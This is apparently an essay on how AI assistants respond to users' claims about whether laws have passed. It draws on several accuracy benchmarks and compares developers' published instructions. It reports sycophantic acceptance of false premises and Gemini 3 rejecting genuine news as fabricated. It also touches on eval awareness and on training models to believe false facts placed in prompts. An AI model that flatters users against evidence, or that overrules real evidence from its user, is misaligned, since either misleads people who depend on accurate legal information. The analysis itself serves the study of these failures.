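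The 20 per cent is the more useful figure for judging whether an assistant gets facts right, but it isn't an error rate for law, because few of the questions were about law. Assistants had the most trouble with stories that changed quickly. Of the answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, 47 per cent had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Questions about a bill in its final weeks are probably more like the earthquake question, because the bill's status can change quickly.

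In one of the legal errors, Gemini told the BBC that a change in the law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes in Britain, when the change banned their sale and supply. A user who says "disposable vapes are banned now" may be right, and an assistant that checks only whether the ban exists will confirm it. If the user is a shopper worried about a fine, the assistant also has to check whom the ban applies to.

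Gemini also denied something true. In June 2025, a Portuguese broadcaster asked it why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini called this "a misconception" and suggested that science-fiction films might have confused the user. Two astronauts had spent more than nine months on the International Space Station, instead of the planned eight days, after a fault in their spacecraft. They were back on Earth by June, and Gemini answered as if the question were about the present. An assistant that checks only a law's current status could easily make the same mistake. If a user asks why a court blocked the law for a few months, the assistant may reply that no court did.

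### Questions about British public services

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, led a much larger test of government information. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) scraped 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website, and had a language model turn them into 22,066 questions with reference answers. They asked each of 11 models either 7,355 or 500 of the questions, without web search.

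Each answer was split into individual claims and scored from 0 to 1. The score rises with the share of claims that the reference answer supports and with how much of the reference answer the model covers. Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model's median was higher than its average, which means that most answers were good and a minority were very poor, and a user can't easily tell which kind they got. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 and an average of 0.81.

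The scores are probably somewhat generous. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference answer did. An average of 0.87 is possible only if the reference supported at least 77 per cent of the model's claims, which is hard to believe when the reference is much shorter. A small language model checked the claims and may have accepted unsupported ones, although the researchers found that it agreed well with people on a sample.

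Some errors were about where a rule applies. The Open Data Institute reports that Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. Llama 3.1 8B said that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order, which could lead a parent to spend money unnecessarily.

If a model points out a mistaken assumption in a question without otherwise answering it, Majithia and colleagues count this as an abstention and leave it out of the accuracy score. They do the same if the model says that it may be wrong because its knowledge is limited. This made little difference here, since no model abstained on more than 1.4 per cent of the questions in the main test. But in a test with many false claims about the status of legislation, a model that replied "that bill hasn't passed" would get no credit.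 The reference answers also date quickly, as the researchers acknowledge, and a model with newer information would then have correct answers marked wrong.

The British government has built an assistant, GOV.UK Chat, which draws only on guidance published on gov.uk. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), its accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest tests to 90 per cent. The assessors were strict, and many of the answers they marked as inaccurate addressed only part of the question. This fits the German finding that a restricted set of official texts helps. However, the government was testing its own product, and official guidance simplifies the law. If a clause changed last week, the assistant's answer would also depend on whether the guidance had been updated since.

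### Voting rules before the 2026 US elections

Voting rules are a hard test because each state has its own, and legislatures and courts often change them shortly before an election. Several groups tested assistants ahead of the November 2026 midterms.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The study also reported that 90 per cent of these answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but that figure combines very different faults. Neither figure measures errors about voting rules specifically, because the questions covered election news in general.

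The States United Democracy Center (2026), a non-profit that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 answers from autumn 2025 and the following winter. It found improvements, but the assistants sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. That omission matters most when a rule has just changed, because a voter who gets an outdated answer without the official address probably won't discover the error.

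De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, collected 2,400 answers, 400 from each of six models, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. The Institute adapted the prompts to ten states, which it chose partly because their election rules had recently changed or might change through lawsuits or pending bills. This is a sensible way to choose test cases for status claims as well. An assistant with old information will answer correctly about a state whose rules have stayed the same for years, so a test that includes many such states will make outdated answers look rarer than they are in the states where they do harm.

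### Few tests include a user's claim

Almost all of these studies score answers to questions. Very few include a user's claim that a law has passed, changed or lapsed. The German questions describe an event and its date without mentioning any amendment. The Chinese judgments contain only facts and demands. *LexKairos* includes questions about whether a version was in force, but words them neutrally. The Stanford team included false premises, but these were about court decisions and judges, and the models it tested are years out of date.

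The error rates therefore don't carry over directly to status claims. Suppose the German tenant writes, "Since January a tenant can object by email, so is mine valid?" The message now contains the fact that ChatGPT-5.1 lacked, and a model that simply accepted the claim would answer correctly. Its score would rise well above 40 per cent although its own knowledge of German law had not improved. The same model would answer wrongly if the claim were false, for instance if the tenant had sent the email in December 2024 and wrote that the new rule already applied then. A test has to include both true and false claims and count errors on each separately.

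## Accepting false claims and denying true ones

Hardly anyone has tested how assistants respond to false claims about recent bills, but a Stanford-led team has tested how they respond to false claims about recent news. There is less evidence on assistants denying true claims, and much of it consists of users' reports about one model, Gemini 3.

### Six chatbots and the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots on news only hours old. On each of 14 days in February 2026, a language model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from the articles of each of six regional BBC services. Each question gave the date, asked for a specific detail and offered five answers. All the chatbots could search the web, and their knowledge cutoffs were before February 2026.

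Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent of the 2,100 questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0 per cent, GPT-5 85.0 per cent, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini 69.0 per cent. The models chose their answers from a list, which is easier than answering unaided. Without the options, accuracy on one day's questions fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

Switching off web search lowered the chatbots' scores on the US and Canadian questions by 31 to 46 points. They still got 51 to 61 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing, because they already had a lot of background information about the people and places in the news. Similarly, an assistant may have information about a bill's sponsors, clauses and timetable but not the result of last week's vote, so a well-informed reply about a bill doesn't show that the assistant's information about its status is current.

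Most of the 1,497 wrong answers came from faulty searches. In 38.8 per cent of them the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in another 32.7 per cent it found a page on the right subject that gave different details. Chatbots that found a correct source almost always took the right answer from it. All six did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 per cent against 89 to 91 per cent for the other services, largely because their searches turned up English pages with different facts. Chatbots probably have the same problem with claims about a law whose official text and local coverage are not in English.

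Only 23 errors, or 1.5 per cent, came from losing a qualifier, such as treating something "proposed" as "enacted". This does not show that assistants rarely confuse bills with laws, because the questions covered all kinds of news and most gave no opportunity to make that mistake. Similar errors may also have been counted in other categories. Suzgun and colleagues note, for example, that models confused the date of a decree with the date of the vote before it, and that such mix-ups were often counted as errors from pages with different details. Three language models sorted the errors, and all three agreed on only 54.5 per cent of them.

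### When the question contains a falsehood

For the false-premise test, the team changed one fact in each of 100 US and Canadian questions and added a sixth option, such as "None of the above". One question was based on the death of the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson at 84. The team altered it to say that his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., had died at 84, and asked for the son's birth name. GPT-5 gave the son's name and cited two web pages for it, without mentioning that he was alive.

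The four models in this test scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions. On questions with false premises, they scored between 19 and 70 per cent, and random guessing would have scored about 17. The table combines figures from the paper and from the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

| Model | Flagged the false premise | Chose the right answer |
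|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Suzgun and colleagues count a premise as accepted whenever a model did not flag it, so acceptance ranges from 20 per cent for Gemini to 64 per cent for GPT-5. This slightly overstates Grok's acceptance, because Grok must have chosen the right answer to at least 11 questions without flagging anything. It could have done so if its search found facts that fitted none of the first five options, in which case the user would learn that something was wrong but not what it was.

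Claude had the opposite problem. It flagged 78 false premises but got only 46 answers right, so it chose a wrong answer at least 32 times after flagging the falsehood. Sometimes it failed to find the true facts, and sometimes it chose an option that contradicted its own reasoning. A model may also answer the question the user probably meant. One altered question attributed the Center for Progressive Reform's figure of 53 per cent to the Heritage Foundation. A model that pointed this out and then chose 53 per cent would have scored as wrong, though most users would be happy with that answer. The accuracy scores may therefore understate how useful Claude and Gemini were.

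Noticing that a claim about a law's status is false is useful even if the assistant can't find the correct status. Suppose a user asks which state AI laws survive "now that the moratorium is law". An assistant that notices the mistake can warn the user, even if it can't find out what happened to the moratorium clause. If it only lists every state's AI laws as still valid, the list is correct, but the user still believes the moratorium is law.

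### How a search can support the user's mistake

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. Suzgun and colleagues describe a form of it in which the model takes the user's version of events as fact, then searches for material that fits it. The two pages that GPT-5 cited about Jesse Jackson Jr. could be right about his name without indicating whether he was alive.

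If a user asks what the AI moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act requires of states, a search will tend to return articles from June 2025 that describe the clause in detail. Every sentence of an answer based on those articles could match its source, but the answer would still be wrong because the Senate removed the clause in July. The assistant has to check whether the clause became law before looking up what it requires.

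This explanation fits the results, but the team inferred it from the models' answers and sources and did not report an experiment that changed only the search queries. Some models may therefore have searched neutrally and still accepted the false premise.

Suzgun and colleagues call the false-premise results suggestive and do not offer them as an error rate for everyday use. The results cover four days of English-language news, and one model made all the alterations by the same method. Real users' mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, which may have put some of the chatbots at a disadvantage. Newer models have since replaced all the chatbots tested. The small changes in this test are more like a false claim about one clause than a false claim that a whole bill passed, which may be easier to catch because most recent articles about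 the bill would contradict it.

Developers' instructions may also affect how a model handles claims about recent events. Of the five main products in the study, only Grok and Claude had published system prompts that the researchers could quote. Grok's prompt described its knowledge as continuously updated, with "no strict knowledge cutoff". Claude's prompt gave a cutoff and instructed the model to tell users that it often can't know about later events. Claude flagged more false premises than Grok, but the researchers do not attribute the difference to the prompts, because the products also differ in their training data and search systems.

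### Corrections that users miss

Even when a model corrects a false claim, the user may miss the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with false statements made from exam questions in five languages. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given each statement in several prompts. One prompt asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned it while asking for search terms or academic papers.

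The models objected to the false statement in 65.3 per cent of their replies to students and professors. Most models objected less often than when asked directly whether the statement was true, so they let through errors they could recognise. In 29.4 per cent of these replies, the model mixed its objection with agreement or praise, usually putting the agreement first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 60.1 per cent.

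Three hundred people then rated each statement's accuracy before and after reading replies to it. For English and German speakers, only an explicit correction reliably reduced belief in the false statement. Even then, only 46.7 per cent of final ratings in English and 43.8 per cent in German were "somewhat" or "very inaccurate", compared with about 29 per cent after a purely indirect correction. For Chinese speakers, only replies that agreed first and then objected indirectly changed beliefs significantly. The three groups also differed in education, so language may not explain the different results.

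The length of the replies probably contributed, since they averaged 47 lines and only two or three of those contained the objection. The participants were paid crowdworkers reading about technical subjects, and someone with a legal deadline would presumably read more carefully. But a correction to a status claim can also be just one line in a long compliance plan.

Models also objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend, even though they could often identify it as false. Giving more weight to the textbook would be reasonable if a model couldn't judge the statement itself, since textbooks are right more often than friends.

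A textbook may explain well how a rule works, but it can be years out of date, so a friend who watched yesterday's vote may be a better source on the law's current status. An assistant should therefore give more weight to how recently the user's source could have learned about it than to how respectable the source sounds.

### How the wording of a claim changes the response

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 ways of stating the same falsehood. The researchers used facts that each model could answer correctly without help, such as the capital of France. They stated a false alternative, then asked the model about both versions. A model counted as persuaded only if it affirmed the false version and rejected the true one. The team analysed 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The table gives some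 of the wordings that had a significant effect on average, with new examples about a bill.

| Wording | Example | Compared with the average wording |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Remember that the bill passed." | More persuasive |
| Appeal to authority | "According to the official gazette, the bill passed." | More persuasive |
| Emotional appeal | "Just accept that the bill passed!" | More persuasive |
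| Someone else's belief | "My brother thinks the bill passed." | Less persuasive |
| Low certainty | "The bill might have passed." | Less persuasive |
| Question | "Didn't the bill pass?" | Less persuasive |

Some of these differences are sensible. "Might have passed" is weaker evidence than a plain statement, and a mention of the official gazette is stronger evidence if the user has read it. But a command or an angry tone is no evidence about what a parliament did. The models also tended to accept statements phrased the way adults talk to small children.

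All the claims in the test were false, so a model that rejected everything users said would have got the best possible result, even though it would also deny every true claim. The test also counts a model as persuaded if it goes along with "Suppose London is the capital of France", although that is arguably what the user wanted. The larger Llama and Gemma models were harder to persuade, so current assistants probably resist better on facts they know well. When a claim is about an event after its training cutoff, a model has no such fact to rely on, and the wording may matter more.

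Sometimes a user's belief matters even if it is false. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a study of 24 models. When a user wrote "I believe that…", the newer models were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge the belief if it was false than if it was true, and corrected the fact instead. Someone who writes "I believe the bill passed" usually needs that correction. But a user might want help with a witness statement that says "When I signed the contract, I believed the act was in force." The assistant can point out that the act was not in force, but it should not deny that the user believed it was or change the statement to remove the mistake.

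### Gemini 3 and the date

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Gemini 3 and could not convince it that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces his account, in which the model accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it replied that they were AI-generated and pointed to small details that supposedly gave them away. Karpathy then realised that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the date and accepted that he had been right.

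A model can't learn anything from the user if it dismisses each genuine article as another fake because the article describes events missing from its training data. Such a model would treat better evidence as a more elaborate trick, and it would also reject the text of a new act if a user pasted it.

Users still reported similar behaviour in February 2026, when the model knew the date and could search. One user who read summaries of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning found that the model mistook real search results from 2026 for satire, a simulation or a test of how it handled hypothetical events. When the user asked who led the US Department of War, the model questioned whether the news reports were real but then gave the right name. By this user's account, its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the disbelief mostly wasted time.

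The BBC test, held in the same month, had a similar result. Suzgun and colleagues found that 21.2 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's errors came from overruling the evidence it had retrieved, compared with 5.8 to 9.7 per cent for the other chatbots. But Gemini made few errors of any kind, so these were only about 1.3 per cent of its answers. The same calculation gives roughly 1 per cent for GPT-5 and under half a per cent for Grok 4. Some of these errors did not involve dates. So Gemini seldom rejected the news in its final answer when it had the date and a working search tool.

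Users and researchers have suggested several causes, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

Karpathy suspected that his early version of the model had an outdated system prompt. The lack of search clearly mattered in his case, because the model accepted the date as soon as he turned search on. This can't explain the reports from February.

An old training cutoff probably explains why models doubt recent news at all, but it doesn't explain why Gemini 3's doubts were so strong, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the same cutoff and GPT-5 had an earlier one. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024. Its official cutoff was January 2025, ten months before its release, so almost any news from late 2025 was new to it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns developers that the model may fall back on its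 training data when the text they supply contradicts real-world facts.

A model trained on thousands of artificial tests may assume that an unfamiliar situation is also invented. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* offers indirect support for this. In three sets of safety tests, Gemini sometimes reasoned that the situation was a puzzle or a simulation. But those situations were invented, so the results do not show that Gemini mistakes real news for fiction.

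Developers train models to distrust hidden instructions in web pages, and some users think this training has made Gemini suspicious of web pages in general. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has published evidence for it.

None of these causes would be unique to Gemini. ChatGPT also wrongly denied that the United States had captured Maduro. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, asked newer models from five companies whether news articles dated after their training were fabricated. The models labelled the invented articles as fabricated, but also nearly half of the genuine ones.

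### Why reducing one error can increase the other

Suppose a model without search receives 100 claims that a bill has passed, of which 70 are true, and it has no way to tell which ones. It disputes a fifth of each kind, or 6 false claims and 14 true ones. After its developer trains it to be less sycophantic, it disputes three-fifths of each. It then accepts 12 false claims instead of 24, but denies 42 true ones instead of 14. If the developer tests the model only on false claims, the results will show the improvement but not the increase in false denials.

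*Pushback in a Haystack* reports that models objected to more false statements when they were made to begin their replies with "Wait a minute". In some cases, they objected as often as when someone asked directly whether the statement was true. But they also objected to more true statements, which offset some of the improvement.

Training a model to defer can instead make it accept false claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to make models believe facts in a marked part of the prompt. The trained models believed 74 to 100 per cent of a selection of clearly false claims from public datasets when the claims were placed there. A developer could use this part of the prompt to tell a model about new laws, provided only the developer can write in it. If the model treated users' messages the same way, any user could convince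 it that any bill had passed.

A model can also make both errors with the same material. When asked, the models that Zhang and Stadie tested said that invented articles were fabricated, but they still followed them when making forecasts. Making the models act on their suspicions would not have been a good solution. If 5 in 100 articles were fabricated, a model that rejected all 5 and 45 per cent of the rest would reject about 43 genuine articles, so about nine in ten of its rejections would be wrong.

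Better information can reduce both errors. Among the four chatbots in the BBC study's false-premise test, Grok 4 tied for the best score on the ordinary questions and did best on the altered ones, while GPT-5 came last on both. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary questions gave the chatbots no option to reject a true premise. Still, better search helps an assistant confirm true claims as well as catch false ones. Developers should therefore give an assistant the date, a search tool and access to official records before they train it to agree more or less often.

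### When to defer and when to correct

An assistant should defer to the user when the user is in a better position to know, and correct the user when it has better evidence. The table shows how this applies to the most common kinds of claim.

| What the assistant has to go on | Example | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| An official record that confirms the claim | In December 2026, a user says the EU's high-risk AI duties have moved to December 2027 | Accept it |
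| An official record that contradicts the claim | A user says the AI moratorium became law with H.R. 1 | Correct it |
| No search, and the event was likely to happen after the cutoff | A bill that needed only a signature has become law | Work from the claim, but treat it as unconfirmed |
| No search, and the event was possible but unlikely | A newly introduced bill has become law | Leave the claim open |
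| No search, and a famous event supposedly happened years before the cutoff | A well-known act was repealed, but the model remembers it as still in force | Dispute it |
| The user's own circumstances | The day the user's job ended | Accept it |

An assistant can accept what users say about their own lives without accepting their view of the law. If a British worker writes in December 2026, "My boss says the six-month rule already applies, and I was dismissed yesterday," the assistant can accept that the boss said this and that the dismissal happened yesterday. It should still correct the claim that the rule already applies, because the rule starts on 1 January 2027.

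When an assistant can't search, a user who mentions a recent vote probably has newer information than the model, so the assistant has no grounds for saying "that bill hasn't passed". It shouldn't confirm the vote either. If the user only wants help understanding the bill, the assistant can go ahead. It should be more careful if the user plans to do something hard to undo, such as dropping preparations for a deadline, because a wrong guess would do far more damage.

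Assistants should correct a claim that goes further than the user's own evidence. If a user cites the House vote on the AI for Main Street Act as proof that the bill is law, the assistant can accept that the vote happened and correct the conclusion without treating the user as unreliable.

When an assistant questions a claim and the user replies, "No, it definitely passed," the user has added confidence but no new fact. People often repeat a claim when someone doubts them, whether or not they are right. In the odds calculation described earlier, a newly introduced bill had about a 38 per cent chance of being law after a user said so. If 80 per cent of users repeat a true claim when questioned and 60 per cent repeat a false one, the second assertion raises this chance only to about 45 per cent. A third would add even less, since someone who has insisted once will probably insist again. Du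 and colleagues found that emotional appeals persuade models more than most other wordings do, which suggests that assistants may give insistence too much weight, though the study tested only single messages.

When a user repeats a claim the assistant has disputed, the assistant should check its own work. If it hasn't searched, it should search now. If it has, it should consider whether the user means a different bill or is using "passed" for a vote in one chamber. If it denied the claim only because it had no memory of the event, the denial was a mistake, and the assistant should withdraw it even though the user has offered nothing new. If it had read the official record, it should look once for a newer entry and, if there isn't one, keep its answer even if the user gets annoyed.

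An assistant should consider new evidence even if it arrives in an angry message. A public law number, a signing date or a link to the official text gives the assistant something specific to look up. If it has no search tool, it should weigh the evidence as it would have at the start of the conversation, and it should not dismiss a document as fake just because it is dated later than the assistant's training data.

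## What the reply should say

After an assistant decides whether to accept a status claim, correct it or leave it open, it has to write a reply the user can act on. Anthropic and OpenAI publish instructions that affect such replies. The instructions agree on most points but offer little guidance on helping someone whose claim the assistant can't check.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German page that reproduces the English prompt for Claude's website and apps, gives Claude's knowledge cutoff as the end of June 2026. Under the prompt, Claude should answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone today. For later events, it should admit that it often can't know either way, give its most recent information, note that this may be outdated and suggest a web search. The rule that Claude "neither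 confirms nor denies post-Jun 2026 claims it can't verify without search" applies directly to claims about the status of legislation.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document about how its models should behave, addresses similar questions. The table uses the version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, so the current wording may differ.

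| Situation | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't check a recent event | Neither confirm nor deny it, and suggest a web search | Qualify the answer, especially if a mistake would be costly |
| The user is wrong | Push back, but kindly | Correct the error gently, and don't change the facts to suit the user |
| The question is about law | Give facts instead of confident recommendations, and note that Claude isn't a lawyer | Give information without definitive advice, and add a short disclaimer |
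| The answer needs a caveat | Keep it brief and spend most of the reply on the answer | Include it when it would or should affect what the user does |

Models don't always meet these goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind updates to it.

Two of OpenAI's examples resemble claims about a bill's status. In one, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The good reply follows a web search and gives an estimate with its date and source, while the bad one presents a 2022 census figure as current. In the other, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The good reply describes what the reports suggest and adds that neither company has confirmed it. A bad reply says only that the matter is speculation and hard to judge. An assistant can follow the good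 reply's approach when newspapers have reported a vote that the official record doesn't show yet.

Anthropic has changed its wording over time. In the prompts for Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) and Opus 4.7 (April 2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude "avoids agreeing with or denying" claims about later events, because it can't verify them when search is off. Anthropic also told Claude to add a caveat whenever it was not "absolutely certain" that what it remembered was true and relevant, which, taken literally, would mean a caveat on nearly every answer. The September prompt only requires one when Claude is not "certain".

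The April prompt also told Claude to use a search tool, if it had one, before asking the user for missing information, and to search again if the first results were off target. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 does not repeat this. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports asking Fable 5.1 about its instructions and getting a description of separate blocks on web search and citations that Anthropic had not published. This account may contain mistakes, but outsiders probably can't see all the instructions that apply when Claude searches.

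### What the instructions leave open

If Claude followed "neither confirms nor denies" literally, it would give the same reply to every unverified claim, however likely the claim was to be true. Suppose Claude remembers one bill as newly introduced and another as waiting for a signature, and a user says both are now law. In the earlier calculation, the first claim was about 38 per cent likely to be true and the second about 99.7 per cent.

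But under the same passage, Claude should also answer like a well-informed person from June 2026. That person would say the second bill only needed a signature when they last heard, so it has almost certainly become law. The two instructions are compatible if "confirm" means stating as fact that an event happened, since Claude could still estimate how likely it is. Anthropic could add a sentence to the prompt to make this explicit.

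The instruction also works only if Claude knows when the supposed event happened. A user who writes "the bill has passed" often gives no date, and the vote may have taken place in the last months before the cutoff, a period about which Claude needs to be just as careful.

A different rule in the same prompt shows why developers can't simply tell a model to trust its memory. Claude may reproduce song lyrics from before 1929, but Anthropic instructs it to rely on its own knowledge of a song's date, not on what the user says. This makes sense because the songs are old enough for the training data to cover them, and a user who wants the lyrics has a reason to give a false date. But a vote held last week is usually too recent for the training data, and a user who mentions it usually has no reason to lie about it.

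### The parts of a reply

Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5, which Willison reproduced, includes a passage about US export controls that gives Claude the dates of the events, a link to a statement, and a warning that things may have changed since. A user needs the same information, along with an explanation of what it means for their claim and plans.

| Part | Example | When to shorten it or leave it out |
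|---|---|---|
| The latest known status, with its date | "In January 2026, this was still a proposal." | When the answer doesn't depend on the law |
| What this means for the claim | "It may have become law since, but I can't check." | When the status makes it obvious |
| What follows if the claim is true, and if it is false | "If it's law, you have until December 2027. If not, the deadline is 2 August." | When a search has settled the matter, so only one consequence applies |
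| Where to check | "Look for an amending regulation in the Official Journal." | When nothing depends on the answer, or when a link to the record is enough |

The date in the first part has to be the date of the information. If a model's information that a bill is in committee dates from June, a reply in December shouldn't say that "the bill is currently in committee". After a search, the reply should give the date of the latest official action.

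The reply should start with what the user most needs, and the other parts can follow in any order. If the user asked a yes-or-no question and the answer is clear, the reply should start with "yes" or "no". If the user is about to do something they can't undo, it should start with the reason to wait.

For uncertain claims, OpenAI recommends ordinary phrases such as "I think" and "if my information is up to date", and advises against percentages unless someone asks for them. This suits the four rough levels of likelihood suggested earlier. An assistant can write "I doubt it" for an unlikely claim, "I can't tell" for an open one, "probably" for a likely one and "almost certainly" for the highest level.

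### How sure an assistant should be before it commits

OpenAI ranks the possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. When to hedge depends on how much worse each response is than the one before, which the ranking doesn't specify.

Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −6 points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it confidently earns an average of 2*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 6 points. Giving it with a hedge earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points. The confident answer is better when *p* is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

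An assistant can also give a conditional answer, such as "If the bill is law, you have to register by March. If it isn't, nothing changes." This is right in either case if the assistant knows both rules, but the user still has to find out which one applies. If a conditional answer earns half a point, it scores better than a hedged answer when *p* is below 75 per cent. The second row of the table shows the results with larger penalties for errors, −5 points for a hedged wrong answer and −20 for a confident one.

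| Stakes | Conditional answer is best | Hedged answer is best | Confident answer is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 75% | 75–83% | Above 83% |
| High | Below 92% | 92–94% | Above 94% |

The points are only illustrative, but higher stakes generally make conditional answers worthwhile over a wider range. At high stakes, there is almost no range left for a hedged answer. Someone with a lot to lose gains little from "the deadline has probably moved", because they will have to check anyway and need to know what to do in the meantime.

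If the assistant doesn't know what the law would require, it can't give a useful conditional answer, so it should describe the last legislative stage it knows of and say that it doesn't know the rest.

### Six claims and how to answer them

In December 2026, a company that makes recruitment software asks whether the EU's high-risk AI deadline has really moved to December 2027, because it is planning next year's work. The assistant searches and finds the amending law in the Official Journal. It could reply:

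> Yes, the high-risk duties for recruitment software now start on 2 December 2027. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. It didn't delay the whole AI Act, so the dates for your other duties, such as transparency, need a separate check.

A bad reply would be "My training data gives 2 August 2026 as the deadline. Some sources suggest that this may have changed, but laws change often, so please consult a lawyer." This starts with the outdated date and then hedges about a settled fact. "Some sources" is also so vague that the user can't tell the assistant has read the official text.

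Another company asks which state AI laws it can ignore "now that the AI moratorium is law". The search contradicts the claim, so the reply should correct it in the first sentence:

> None on that basis, because the AI moratorium didn't become law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from H.R. 1 on 1 July 2025, three days before the president signed the bill. If you tell me which states you operate in, I can go through their rules with you.

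The words "on that basis" limit the answer to what the assistant has checked, since Congress could restrict state laws through a different act. A worse reply would call the moratorium a major change for companies, describe state laws for a page and mention only near the end that the final bill left the clause out. A busy reader could stop before reaching the correction, even if every statement about the state laws were accurate.

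An assistant can correct a user in its first sentence without being harsh. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions that the Earth is flat. The good reply gives the scientific consensus and asks why the user brought it up, while the bad one apologises and then lectures. When the user insists, the assistant stands by its answer without trying to persuade them. That is enough for a claim about the Earth's shape, but if a company is about to stop obeying state law, the assistant should at least link to the Senate vote.

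Many claims are near misses. On 5 December 2026, a British worker with eight months' service writes, "My boss gave me notice yesterday. The six-month rule is in force now, so can I claim unfair dismissal?" The rule is law but doesn't apply yet. A good reply would be:

> It depends on the day your job ends. The six-month rule covers dismissals that take effect on or after 1 January 2027. If your notice runs into January, eight months' service is enough. If your job ends before then, you normally need two years. When is your last day? I'm not a lawyer and time limits are short, so I'd contact Acas or an adviser soon.

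A short yes or no would be the wrong reply. "Yes, the act became law last December" confuses an act becoming law with its provisions taking effect. "No, you need two years' service" is correct if the job ends in December, but it could lead a worker whose notice ends in January to give up a good claim.

If a user says that Congress has passed the AI for Main Street Act, the reply can be shorter:

> The House passed it 395 to 14, but it isn't law, so it hasn't changed anything for small businesses yet. The latest action I can find is its referral to a Senate committee.

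A bare "yes" or "no" would be a bad reply, because "passed" can mean either event.

The last two replies come from an assistant that can't search. Suppose it is 10 June 2026 and the assistant's knowledge ends in January 2026, as it does for Claude Opus 4.7. A user writes, "A friend told me the EU has delayed its AI rules. Why would it do that?" The user is only curious, and the reasons for the delay are the same whether or not it has taken effect:

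> It may have by now. My information ends in January 2026, when a delay to the rules for high-risk systems was only a proposal. It was proposed mainly because the technical standards companies needed were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them.

A bad reply is "I can neither confirm nor deny that, as it may have happened after my knowledge cutoff. Please turn on web search." It follows one sentence of Anthropic's prompt but doesn't answer the question, which the assistant could answer from memory.

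On the same day, a recruitment-software company writes, "The high-risk deadline is now December 2027, so can I cancel the audit we booked for July?" The claim is false on that date, but some news articles already treat the delay as done, and the assistant can't look it up. It could reply:

> I'd keep the booking until you've checked whether the deadline has changed. I can't search here, and in January 2026, when my information ends, the move to December 2027 was only a proposal. If an amending law has taken effect since then, you can postpone the audit. If not, the deadline is still 2 August 2026, and cancelling could leave you in breach. You can look on EUR-Lex for a regulation that amends the AI Act and check when it enters into force. I'm not a lawyer, so I'd ask yours if the text is unclear.

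A bad reply would agree to the cancellation, set out a new timetable ending in December 2027 and add, "This is not legal advice. Please verify current requirements." That disclaimer could go on any legal answer, so the company wouldn't learn from it which claim to check or what happens if it is wrong.

Telling the company to "keep the booking" is consistent with Anthropic's rule against confident recommendations on legal questions, because the company only has to wait a few minutes before doing something it may be unable to undo, and it still makes the decision about the audit. Avoiding any recommendation would be worse. OpenAI gives a bad example in which a user asks whether to buy a stock, and the assistant declines to answer because it isn't a licensed adviser, then offers only general remarks.

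### Is it evasive to neither confirm nor deny?

Governments often use the phrase "neither confirm nor deny" when they know something and won't reveal it, so it can make an assistant sound secretive when it just has no information about a vote. The assistant can instead write "I can't check that from here", which avoids that impression and explains why it can't confirm the claim.

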